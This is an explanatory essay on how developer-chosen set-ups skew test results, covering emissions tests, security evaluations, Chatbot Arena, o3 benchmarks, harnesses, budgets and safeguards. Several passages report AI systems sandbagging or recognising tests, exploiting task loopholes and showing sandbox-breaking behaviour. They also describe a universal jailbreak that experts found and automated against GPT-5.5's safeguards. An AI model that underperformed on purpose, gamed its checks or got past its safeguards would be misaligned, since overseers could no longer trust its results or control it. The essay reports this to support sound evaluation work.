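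Competitors have the expertise to set up a difficult test and a motive to find faults. But each company was waiting for the other's report on its own models, which might have encouraged both to be polite. The models also ran on their developers' computers, so each tester had to trust that it was getting the model customers used. The two reports came out together on 27 August 2025, after OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

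Singapore has tried a different arrangement that tests applications instead of the underlying models. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot began in February 2025 and matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that a model connected to a company's data and other software can fail in more places, and that the tolerable error rate depends on the use. A hospital, for example, will accept fewer mistakes than a shop with a customer service chatbot.

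The organisation deploying the application submits it for testing and helps the tester understand what could go wrong. Participation is voluntary. In July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. According to the AI Verify Foundation (2025), applications must be in use or intended for use, and must add to what the organisers already know. Results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester.

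The AI Verify Foundation (2026) presented case studies from 13 more pairs, including tests of a hiring assistant and a tool for answering legal questions. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that the scheme had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Even if the organisers published a success rate, it would not apply to AI applications in general, because they choose cases for novelty and deployers choose whether to apply.

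### The case for working with the manufacturer

Defenders of joint testing argue that the manufacturer knows how to set the product up. A security product may need access to several parts of a network, and an outside laboratory that forgot to connect one of them would record a failure that no competent customer would experience. EPA's rules on screening trucks follow the same reasoning, since an engine failure caused by the owner using the wrong fuel is little evidence of how well the manufacturer designed the engine.

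Joint testing can also lead to faster repairs, because the manufacturer's engineers see the detailed results as they come in and can look for the cause of a fault straight away. Hamady and Duncan report that EPA's choice of engines for the truck programme led several manufacturers to start voluntary recalls over defects in their emission controls. EPA can order a recall if a substantial number of properly maintained vehicles do not meet the regulations, as EPA (2019) notes. A manufacturer that found the fault in its own tests would struggle to dispute the test method.

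MITRE likewise says that vendors use its evaluations to improve their products, and SentinelOne praised the evaluations for this even as it withdrew from them. A configuration change during the test is a success if the aim is better security software, because the vendor has found a gap and closed it. The first run is more informative for someone deciding which product to buy today. Much of the disagreement over joint testing comes from using the same results both to improve products and to choose between them.

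Cost is another argument for joint testing. A regulator with a small laboratory could not put portable equipment on trucks from every manufacturer. By making manufacturers pay, EPA obtained data from more than 200,000 miles of driving between the 2012 and 2016 test orders.

### Tuning and selective participation

Critics reply that the manufacturer's expertise also helps it tune a product to the test. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100 per cent in MITRE's evaluations has probably shown only the favourable results, used settings unrealistic for customers, or treated the exercise as a competition. Very sensitive settings, for example, can detect every step of an attack but overwhelm a real security team with false alarms.

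Marking the changed results and using hidden tests like NIST's both help with this, but neither solves the problem of vendors not taking part. MITRE's 2025 results covered 11 vendors, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks among the most notable absences. The average score for 2025 participants can't be compared with the 2022 average, since any difference might come from the vendors that left.

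A vendor's absence is probably weaker evidence of a poor product here than the unravelling argument would suggest, because a strong vendor can also have a good reason to leave. Palo Alto Networks had identified every attack technique in the previous two rounds without delays or configuration changes. Another perfect score would have added little to its reputation, while a single miss could have damaged it. The withdrawals were public, so buyers at least know whose results are missing.

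The truck programme avoids this problem by making participation compulsory. If a manufacturer does not meet its testing obligations, EPA can void the certificate that allows it to sell an engine family. But the manufacturer can still select among individual trucks. If it knows which fleets look after their engines best, it could recruit from those fleets, and every truck might still satisfy the rules.

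### Programme records without an outside comparison

A bad result in a joint programme is usually credible. If a manufacturer's own test of a truck it recruited and prepared shows too much NOx, the fault is probably real, and the problem in the fleet may well be worse. A good result is weaker evidence, because the records cover only the items that entered the programme. Between 2012 and 2016, 94 per cent of the manufacturers' tests met the pass mark for NOx. Clean engines could explain that figure, but so could careful choice of trucks or a test that ignored most of the driving. The second-by-second readings confirmed that the test ignored most of the driving, but they covered only the trucks that were recruited.

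Comparisons within the records can still be useful. MITRE's two runs show how much a vendor gained by changing its settings. NIST's tables fairly compare the submitted algorithms on the same photographs, whether or not customers can buy those algorithms.

In a project outside the programme, universities tested about 200 heavy vehicles from model years 2001 to 2019 (California Energy Commission, 2023). Most emitted more in use when conditions differed from those of the official test cycle. This supports Hamady and Duncan's finding about the driving that the programme did not count. The results can't show whether manufacturers picked unusually clean trucks, because the two projects tested different mixes of engines, ages and routes.

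To measure that directly, EPA would have to recruit its own trucks from the same engine families, without the manufacturer's help, and test them the same way. This would be equivalent to the surprise backchecks in Gujarat. If 94 per cent of trucks chosen by manufacturers passed and 84 per cent of those chosen independently did, EPA would need about 150 trucks in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, whereas manufacturers tested 44 under the 2016 orders.

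## AI leaderboard and benchmark scores from developer-chosen models

Meta used the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for its private tests. A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena, the company that now runs the site, says that only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings. The leaderboard began as an academic project in 2023 and soon became the one that AI companies quoted most when they released a model.

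### How votes become a score

A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate chess and video game players. It gives each model a strength θ and assumes that a model with strength θ₁ beats one with strength θ₂ with probability θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂). Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and Arena converts them to a more readable scale:

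score = 1000 + 400 · log₁₀ θ

A model that is 400 points ahead of another should win ten votes out of eleven, and one that is 50 points ahead should win about 57 per cent of the time.

Scores are uncertain because each model gets a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

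### Private tests before release

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025, using records of about 2 million comparisons. Eight of its thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models on the leaderboard. This gave Cohere a commercial interest in the result, but it also let the researchers run live experiments there.

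Arena's public records left out private tests, so researchers ran a script between January and March 2025 that collected 5,864 comparisons and asked each model who had made it. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from universities on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts may be inaccurate because a model can misidentify its maker, and 14 models could not be traced to anyone. The three months fell just before Meta released Llama 4, and other companies may test as many variants before their own launches.

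The paper describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024. That month, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, published rules that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this.

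Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could submit as many models as Arena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of deliberate favouritism, although a small laboratory would still have entered only one variant if it did not know it could enter ten.

### How much of the gain fresh votes remove

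Arena and the researchers disagreed most about how much a developer gains from private testing. The paper's simulated gain of 50 points for 20 variants was a revised figure, and one of its summary boxes still gives about 100 points for ten. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed among the variants' scores. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation had confused real differences between variants with random error, and argued that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. In Arena's own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the best score was about 11 points too high.

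The best-of-N formula explains most of the disagreement. The earlier example with 27 variants assumed an error of 15 points, which corresponds to only about 540 votes, and 18 points of the winner's lead were luck. With 3,000 votes, the winner would lead the average variant by about 42 points, of which only 4 would be luck, so Arena is right that retesting the winning model would barely change its score. With 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current rules, about 11 points would be luck.

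If Arena pools fresh votes with the test votes, adding 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 test votes halves the excess score due to luck. The excess disappears at once if Arena discards the test votes instead.

The other 38 points persist because the winner is better than the average variant, at least according to Arena's voters. That is a real improvement for someone choosing a chatbot, but it misleads someone comparing two companies' methods if one company had 27 attempts and the other had one.

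The researchers also tested the effect on the live leaderboard in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the scores were no evidence of a difference in quality, because their margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But this does not address the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of random difference.

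They then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the second version, though some of the gap may be due to chance. With only two pairs of models, the experiment confirms the effect exists but can't measure how large it usually is.

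### Learning what the voters like

Private testing also gives developers data, because they can see the questions people ask their models. Entering more models brings in more questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

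Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and said the true share was 40.9 per cent. The gap came mostly from differing definitions of "open". The lower figure covered only fully open-source models and left out models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download but under a more restrictive licence. In the paper's revised figures, the two groups add up to 38.6 per cent.

The data are useful because the same questions recur. Cohere's models received 7.3 per cent of their December 2024 questions again, word for word, in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. An OpenAI model then judged each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena visitors. The researchers also ran MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to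 Arena.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as a relative gain of 112 per cent. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses no human votes and does not represent the live leaderboard. The researchers point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that correlation comes from ordinary models and might not hold for one trained specially on Arena's questions. The experiment is good evidence that the data help with Arena-style questions and little else, but it does not show how many points the data would add on Arena.

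The Decoder quotes Arena's broader defence that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people. This argument is more convincing the more closely Arena's visitors resemble a developer's customers. In one set of 33,000 conversations that Arena released, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

The paper also criticised how Arena retired models. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, but Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, while active models are tested on new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one as the mix of questions changed reordered the ranking. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

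### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on Arena. The score belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had "optimized for conversationality", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The version the public could download was different.

Within days, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

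Luck can't explain a fall of 30 places. More votes would not have corrected the error, because they would only have measured the experimental model more precisely. Arena's argument that bias fades works only when the released version is the one tested. The tested version here was close to a golden sample, although Meta had put "Experimental" in its name. Arena could easily compare the two versions without Meta's help because Meta had published the released model's files.

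### What Arena has changed

In its first reply to the paper, Arena said it would mark scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, published broader rules, which mark any score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. The rules also state that developers may test several variants, and refer to a public list of retired models.

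Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added rules that seem designed to prevent a repeat of the Maverick case. Arena can now publish a score up to two weeks before a model's public release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the released one. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Once testing of a public model begins, nobody can pause it or withdraw the result.

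Arena's April 2026 rules let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The current version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that option.

Arena also shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, so readers can see when two models are too close to separate. It sometimes discards old votes as well. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since July Arena has scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast from July 1 onward. Arena gives no reason in the log, but restarting the count would remove the effect of any luck in earlier tests.

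Arena has not adopted the paper's main proposal, which was to permanently publish the score of every variant, including the losing ones. The researchers also suggested limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena initially responded that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. Willison objected that this missed the point because a developer can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. Outsiders still can't apply the best-of-N formula without the losing scores.

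The rule on identical models relies largely on the developer's word, because Arena's policy does not describe how it would detect a difference. Arena may also have a financial reason to avoid offending developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. If much of that comes from companies on the leaderboard, Arena is a little like a laboratory paid by manufacturers to test their toys.

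### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. After release, it scored much lower on two difficult tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, than it had when announced. Both tests have since become less important. AI models now solve nearly all FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) shows that the foundation has moved on to game-based tests scored against human players.

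ARC Prize, a non-profit, tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few patterns of coloured squares. The preview solved 75.7 per cent at about $200 per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent at about $34,400 per puzzle. When ARC Prize tested the released o3, it solved 41 per cent on the low setting and 53 per cent on the medium one. ARC Prize said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that every setting on sale used less computing than the preview. It relabelled its earlier results as "preview".

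The two preview scores come from the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of computing alone. Using 172 times as much computing raised the score by about 12 points. The 23-point gap between the lower-compute preview run and the released model's medium setting is harder to interpret, because both the model and the amount of computing changed. To separate the two causes, ARC Prize would have had to run both models with the same amount of computing, but the preview was not on sale and the released model had no setting that used that much.

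ARC Prize ran the December test itself, and nobody has suggested that the result was wrong. But OpenAI had supplied the model, so ARC Prize's independence did not prevent the mismatch.

A third possible cause is test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 could score over 25 per cent on it "in aggressive test-time compute settings", BusinessGhana reports. In April, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10 per cent.

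Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a more powerful harness or a different set of problems. The collection had grown from 180 problems to 290 in the meantime. Random variation in the choice of problems can't plausibly explain a 15-point gap, but the added problems might have been harder on average. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

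OpenAI said that it had used aggressive settings, so the announcement was not false. But many people who heard "25 per cent" in December would have expected roughly that performance from the product they could use in April.

### Scores that outsiders could reproduce

These cases are well known because the gaps were large, so they can't show how often developers' scores are misleading. Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch compared its own result for the best model it had tested with the published score.

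| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so the comparison would usually miss an exaggeration of less than about 5 points in any one model's score. Mistral's published score came from another evaluator, which the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven together averaged 1.1 points higher. That difference could easily be chance, but it could also be a slight bias,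 though one far smaller than the gaps for o3.

The table also includes Maverick. Meta's published GPQA score for it was close to Epoch AI's measurement, but its Arena score came from a model the public could not download.

Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA scores matched independent ones, with some exceptions, even though evaluators used different instructions and different settings for how varied the answers should be. These differences make the agreement more impressive. In one of the exceptions, Anthropic reported 65 per cent for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55 per cent, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs.

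A developer has less room for selection on a fixed public test because anyone can give the released model the same questions and mark the answers with the same key. If the developer reported a lucky run or tested a special version, the released model would probably score lower, as Maverick did on Arena. The developer can expect someone to check, much as American car makers could expect the EPA to retest their cars. But outsiders can't repeat a private test on Arena, because the questions and voters change and the losing variants are no longer available.

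GPQA scores depend less on the harness and the budget than FrontierMath scores do. On GPQA, a model reads a question and picks one of four answers, while on FrontierMath it may work for a long time and use tools.

A model may have seen the answers to public questions during training. Epoch AI would not detect this by repeating the test, since the released model would have memorised the same answers. Developers can also choose which benchmark scores to publish. If Epoch AI's GPQA score matches the developer's, this shows that the developer reported its released model's score fairly, but the score may still overstate the model's ability in science.

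Even accurate scores may not justify a ranking. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) checked whether each model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was reliably better than the one directly below it. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six fixed tests. In 391 of 394 cases, the difference was too small to support that claim, even if the developer had tried only one variant. The third-place model passed this check, but its lead would not have been convincing if its developer had privately tried three variants.

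Yang and Chen also estimated that 27 private attempts on a test like this require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 unrelated attempts, because variants of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong. The exact number depends on how similar the variants are, which only the developer can check.

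## Experiments that change the configuration of an AI model under test

Outsiders could not separate the possible causes of o3's lower scores after release. Experimenters can separate such causes by keeping a model fixed and changing only its set-up.

### The harness

In the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard, an AI model receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper, gets the code running and answers questions about the results. It is one of nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models, some in more than one harness.

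HAL later added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list three scores for that model on the same 45 tasks:

| Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| HAL's general-purpose harness | 33% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent, which researchers built for this benchmark | 42% | $169 |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool | 78% | $87 |

Opus 4.5 solved 19 tasks in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code, at about half the cost. According to the HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the Claude Code score rose to 95 per cent after the team corrected grading errors. That figure is not comparable with the 42 per cent for CORE-Agent, which comes from the original grading.

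Changing the harness also reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 scored 51 per cent and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent and Opus 4.1 scored 42 per cent. The HAL team was unsure why the ranking changed. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

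Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repeated the comparison on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. At the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 20 in CORE-Agent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 35 against 32, and the reasoning settings differed. Faults in the tasks may therefore have caused much of the original gap.

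The logs help explain GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent. It took its answer from a picture of a chart in 56 per cent of runs there, compared with 1 per cent in Codex, where it usually worked from the program's text output. In one CORE-Agent run, the links to the data were broken, so the model looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. This failure was partly due to the harness, although GPT-5.4 could have repaired the links, as Opus 4.6 did in the same harness.

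OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better at hacking OpenAI's simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, when its harness had "compaction". A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long task it eventually loses access to its early work. Compaction condenses that work and keeps the parts that still matter. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated what the model could do.

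### The budget

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a model can use on a task. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

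Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, so an evaluator that stopped at 2 million would have judged the model nearly harmless. The increase is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would need nearly 50 million more tokens.

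The gains can be larger in cyber ranges, where an attack takes many steps. OpenAI reports that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in AISI's ranges by up to 59 per cent, which would turn a score of 10 into about 16 if the gain is relative. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the scores are lower bounds on what the models could do.

GPT-5.5 completed one of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens, according to OpenAI's system card. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A low rate might not reassure a defender much, because an attacker can try again. If an attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $100 on average. Irregular has proposed cost per success as a measure. AISI found that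 it falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

More compute does not always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort brought no improvement in 21 of them. METR (2026) raised Opus 4.5's budget on its software tasks from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the result barely changed. AISI warns that its own finding may not hold outside hacking.

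AISI also runs some tests with a deliberately small token budget. To compare the length of tasks that different models can handle, it uses a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do, but without the cap the newest ones would succeed too often for the method to work.

### Safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards on biology and hacking, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. The pair therefore provides a natural comparison of the same model under different safeguards.

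The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic published scores for both models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation and computational biology. Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8. This gap of 5.1 points is larger than Fable's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5, a separate Anthropic model. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the scores alone don't rule out chance, but Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its hacking safeguards intervened. In paddo's reading, none of the tasks involved hacking.

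When Fable's safeguards block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. In one test of attacks on coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95 per cent of the requests that testers had sent to Fable 5.1. An evaluator running that test from an ordinary customer account would mostly have measured Opus 4.8. In a test with a stronger attacker, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 cases where Fable answered directly, and every successful attack came through the older model. The safeguard reduced the risk from hacking requests, but in that test it also exposed users to attacks through Opus 4.8.

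Evaluators also have to decide how to score a blocked task. Anthropic counted the replacement model's answer on Terminal-Bench but gave Fable zero for blocked tasks on two other benchmarks. For some biology questions, OpenAI reports the ordinary score alongside a second one that counts every refusal as a correct answer. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, refuses 15 and gets 25 wrong, the two scores are 60 and 75 per cent, and the share it could answer correctly is probably between them.

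Turning off a company's filters does not always stop refusals. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 with the biology filters off, but frequent refusals still limited what it could conclude from one of its tests. OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes both a version that refused less and one that was representative of the launch model.

The size of a safeguard's effect can change quickly. In November, Anthropic released a new pair of systems, again built on one model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so a correction calculated from the September scores would already be out of date.

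### Three claims that need different set-ups

In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims their test supports.

The first claim is that a model can do something when the evaluator tries hard to elicit it. Testing this requires the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably have, usually with refusals reduced. If the evaluator falls short on any of these, the result reflects its set-up as much as the model.

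To show that one model is better than another, evaluators need to test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, and with either a shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. Both models may perform below their best in the shared set-up. This is acceptable if it lowers their performance to a similar degree, but the CORE-Bench results show that a harness can lower one model's performance much more than another's.

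An evaluator who claims that safeguards are strong enough must have tested them switched on, against the most capable attacker they are supposed to stop. AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout a long task. Testing only with simple chat prompts would have made the safeguards look much stronger.

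Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks and obtains these invented results for one model:

| Claim | Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with rivals | Simple shared harness, 10 million tokens, reduced refusals | 40 |
| Strongest capability | Harness with compaction, 100 million tokens, reduced refusals | 62 |
| Strength of safeguards | Same harness and budget, normal safeguards, expert attackers | 9 |

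All three scores are defensible, but each is misleading when used for another purpose. If a rival solves 48 tasks in the simple shared set-up, the developer can't fairly advertise its 62 against the rival's 48, because the rival might reach 70 with a better harness. If a government requires extra protection for any model that solves half the tasks, relying on the score of 40 would wrongly exempt this one. And the score of 9 would be little help in estimating the danger if someone stole the model's file and removed the safeguards.

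The evaluator might also want to know why the score rose from 40 to 62. Suppose the larger budget alone gives 45, because the simple harness loses track of early work, and compaction alone gives 43, because short attempts rarely need it. Adding these gains of 5 and 3 points to the original 40 gives 48. The other 14 points appear only when the evaluator makes both changes, so testing one change at a time would miss most of the effect. AISI had a similar problem when it gave its models a compaction tool so that they could use 50 million tokens. It could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the models.

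The scoring rule can change a result substantially even when the set-up is fixed. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted runs in which the model had exploited a loophole instead of doing the work.

### OpenAI's guidance to evaluators

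OpenAI sends evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run the models through Codex at least once as a baseline, or "common floor". Evaluators can also use other harnesses.

The case for this is that outsiders easily underestimate a model they do not know well, as GPT-5.4's score in CORE-Agent shows. Customers also use Codex, so a test without it might miss what they can already do with the model. And when a test measures dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's advice runs against its commercial interest, which is some reason to trust the advice.

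The playbook suggests Codex's command-line version as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Anyone can inspect its code, but OpenAI optimised it for OpenAI's models. In *DAR* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, most models scored lower on a task with numerical answers in Codex than in the other harnesses available to them. A comparison that used only Codex could therefore unintentionally favour OpenAI.

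A developer's harness is not always the best one even for its own models. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose harnesses by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Code did better than METR's harness for Opus 4.5 in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex did better for GPT-5 in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Some GPT-5 runs in Codex ended with an offer of further help, although there was no user, perhaps because people normally use Codex interactively. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of long tasks, Opus 4.5 did worse in Anthropic's agent framework than without it. With the framework, it started many parallel sub-tasks, used up much of its working space and later invented some of the details it needed.

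*Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids company harnesses because they change between releases and nobody can reproduce a score after an update. An evaluator can reduce this problem by recording the exact version and keeping a copy, at least when the code is open.

OpenAI's influence also extends beyond the harness, because evaluators depend on the company for unreleased models and for records of the models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviewed and approved evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and payment never depended on the results. Still, an evaluator who thought the guidance was bad might have had to ask OpenAI for permission to publish the evidence.

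A sensible remedy is to run both the developer's set-up and the evaluator's own, and publish both scores along with the guidance. The evaluator should choose its own harness before seeing how the developer's performs, and tune it on tasks that it will not use for scoring. For a claim about capability, the higher score is more relevant, because either set-up can miss something the model can do. However, picking the higher score is best-of-N selection with N = 2. If the set-ups are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher one will be about 1.7 points too high on average. That error is small compared with the 44-point gap between Codex and CORE-Agent for GPT-5.4, and readers can allow for it if they see both scores.

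### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. This matters because the model might behave differently as a result, for instance by "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). A language model may recognise a test from the wording of a task without being programmed to, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to program to recognise a laboratory.

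Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by telling it in its instructions that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. On one set of questions, the model had an incentive to score below 50 per cent, but it answered 99.6 per cent correctly. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52 per cent of the samples, some of which explicitly mentioned a sandbagging test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison condition, which had no incentive, so the incentive itself probably revealed to the model that it was being tested.

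GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it suspected a test of its honesty. Only 0.4 per cent of its answers were wrong. Even if all of these came from the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of awareness of being tested, the model still answered about 99.2 per cent of those samples correctly, assuming one answer per sample. So it did not sandbag when it seemed unaware. This check is only partial, because Apollo could count only the awareness that the model put into words.

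For the same reason, a falling count is not necessarily good news. After testing a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo cautioned in a statement quoted by Forkast that less awareness in the written reasoning could mean either that the model was less aware or that its awareness was "less visible to evaluators". METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment when it tested the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic said this made their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

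Outside testers can sometimes detect deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), especially if they can read a model's reasoning, but they cannot yet reliably rule it out. To account for this, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026).

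## Case reports of AI models tested before release and inside developers

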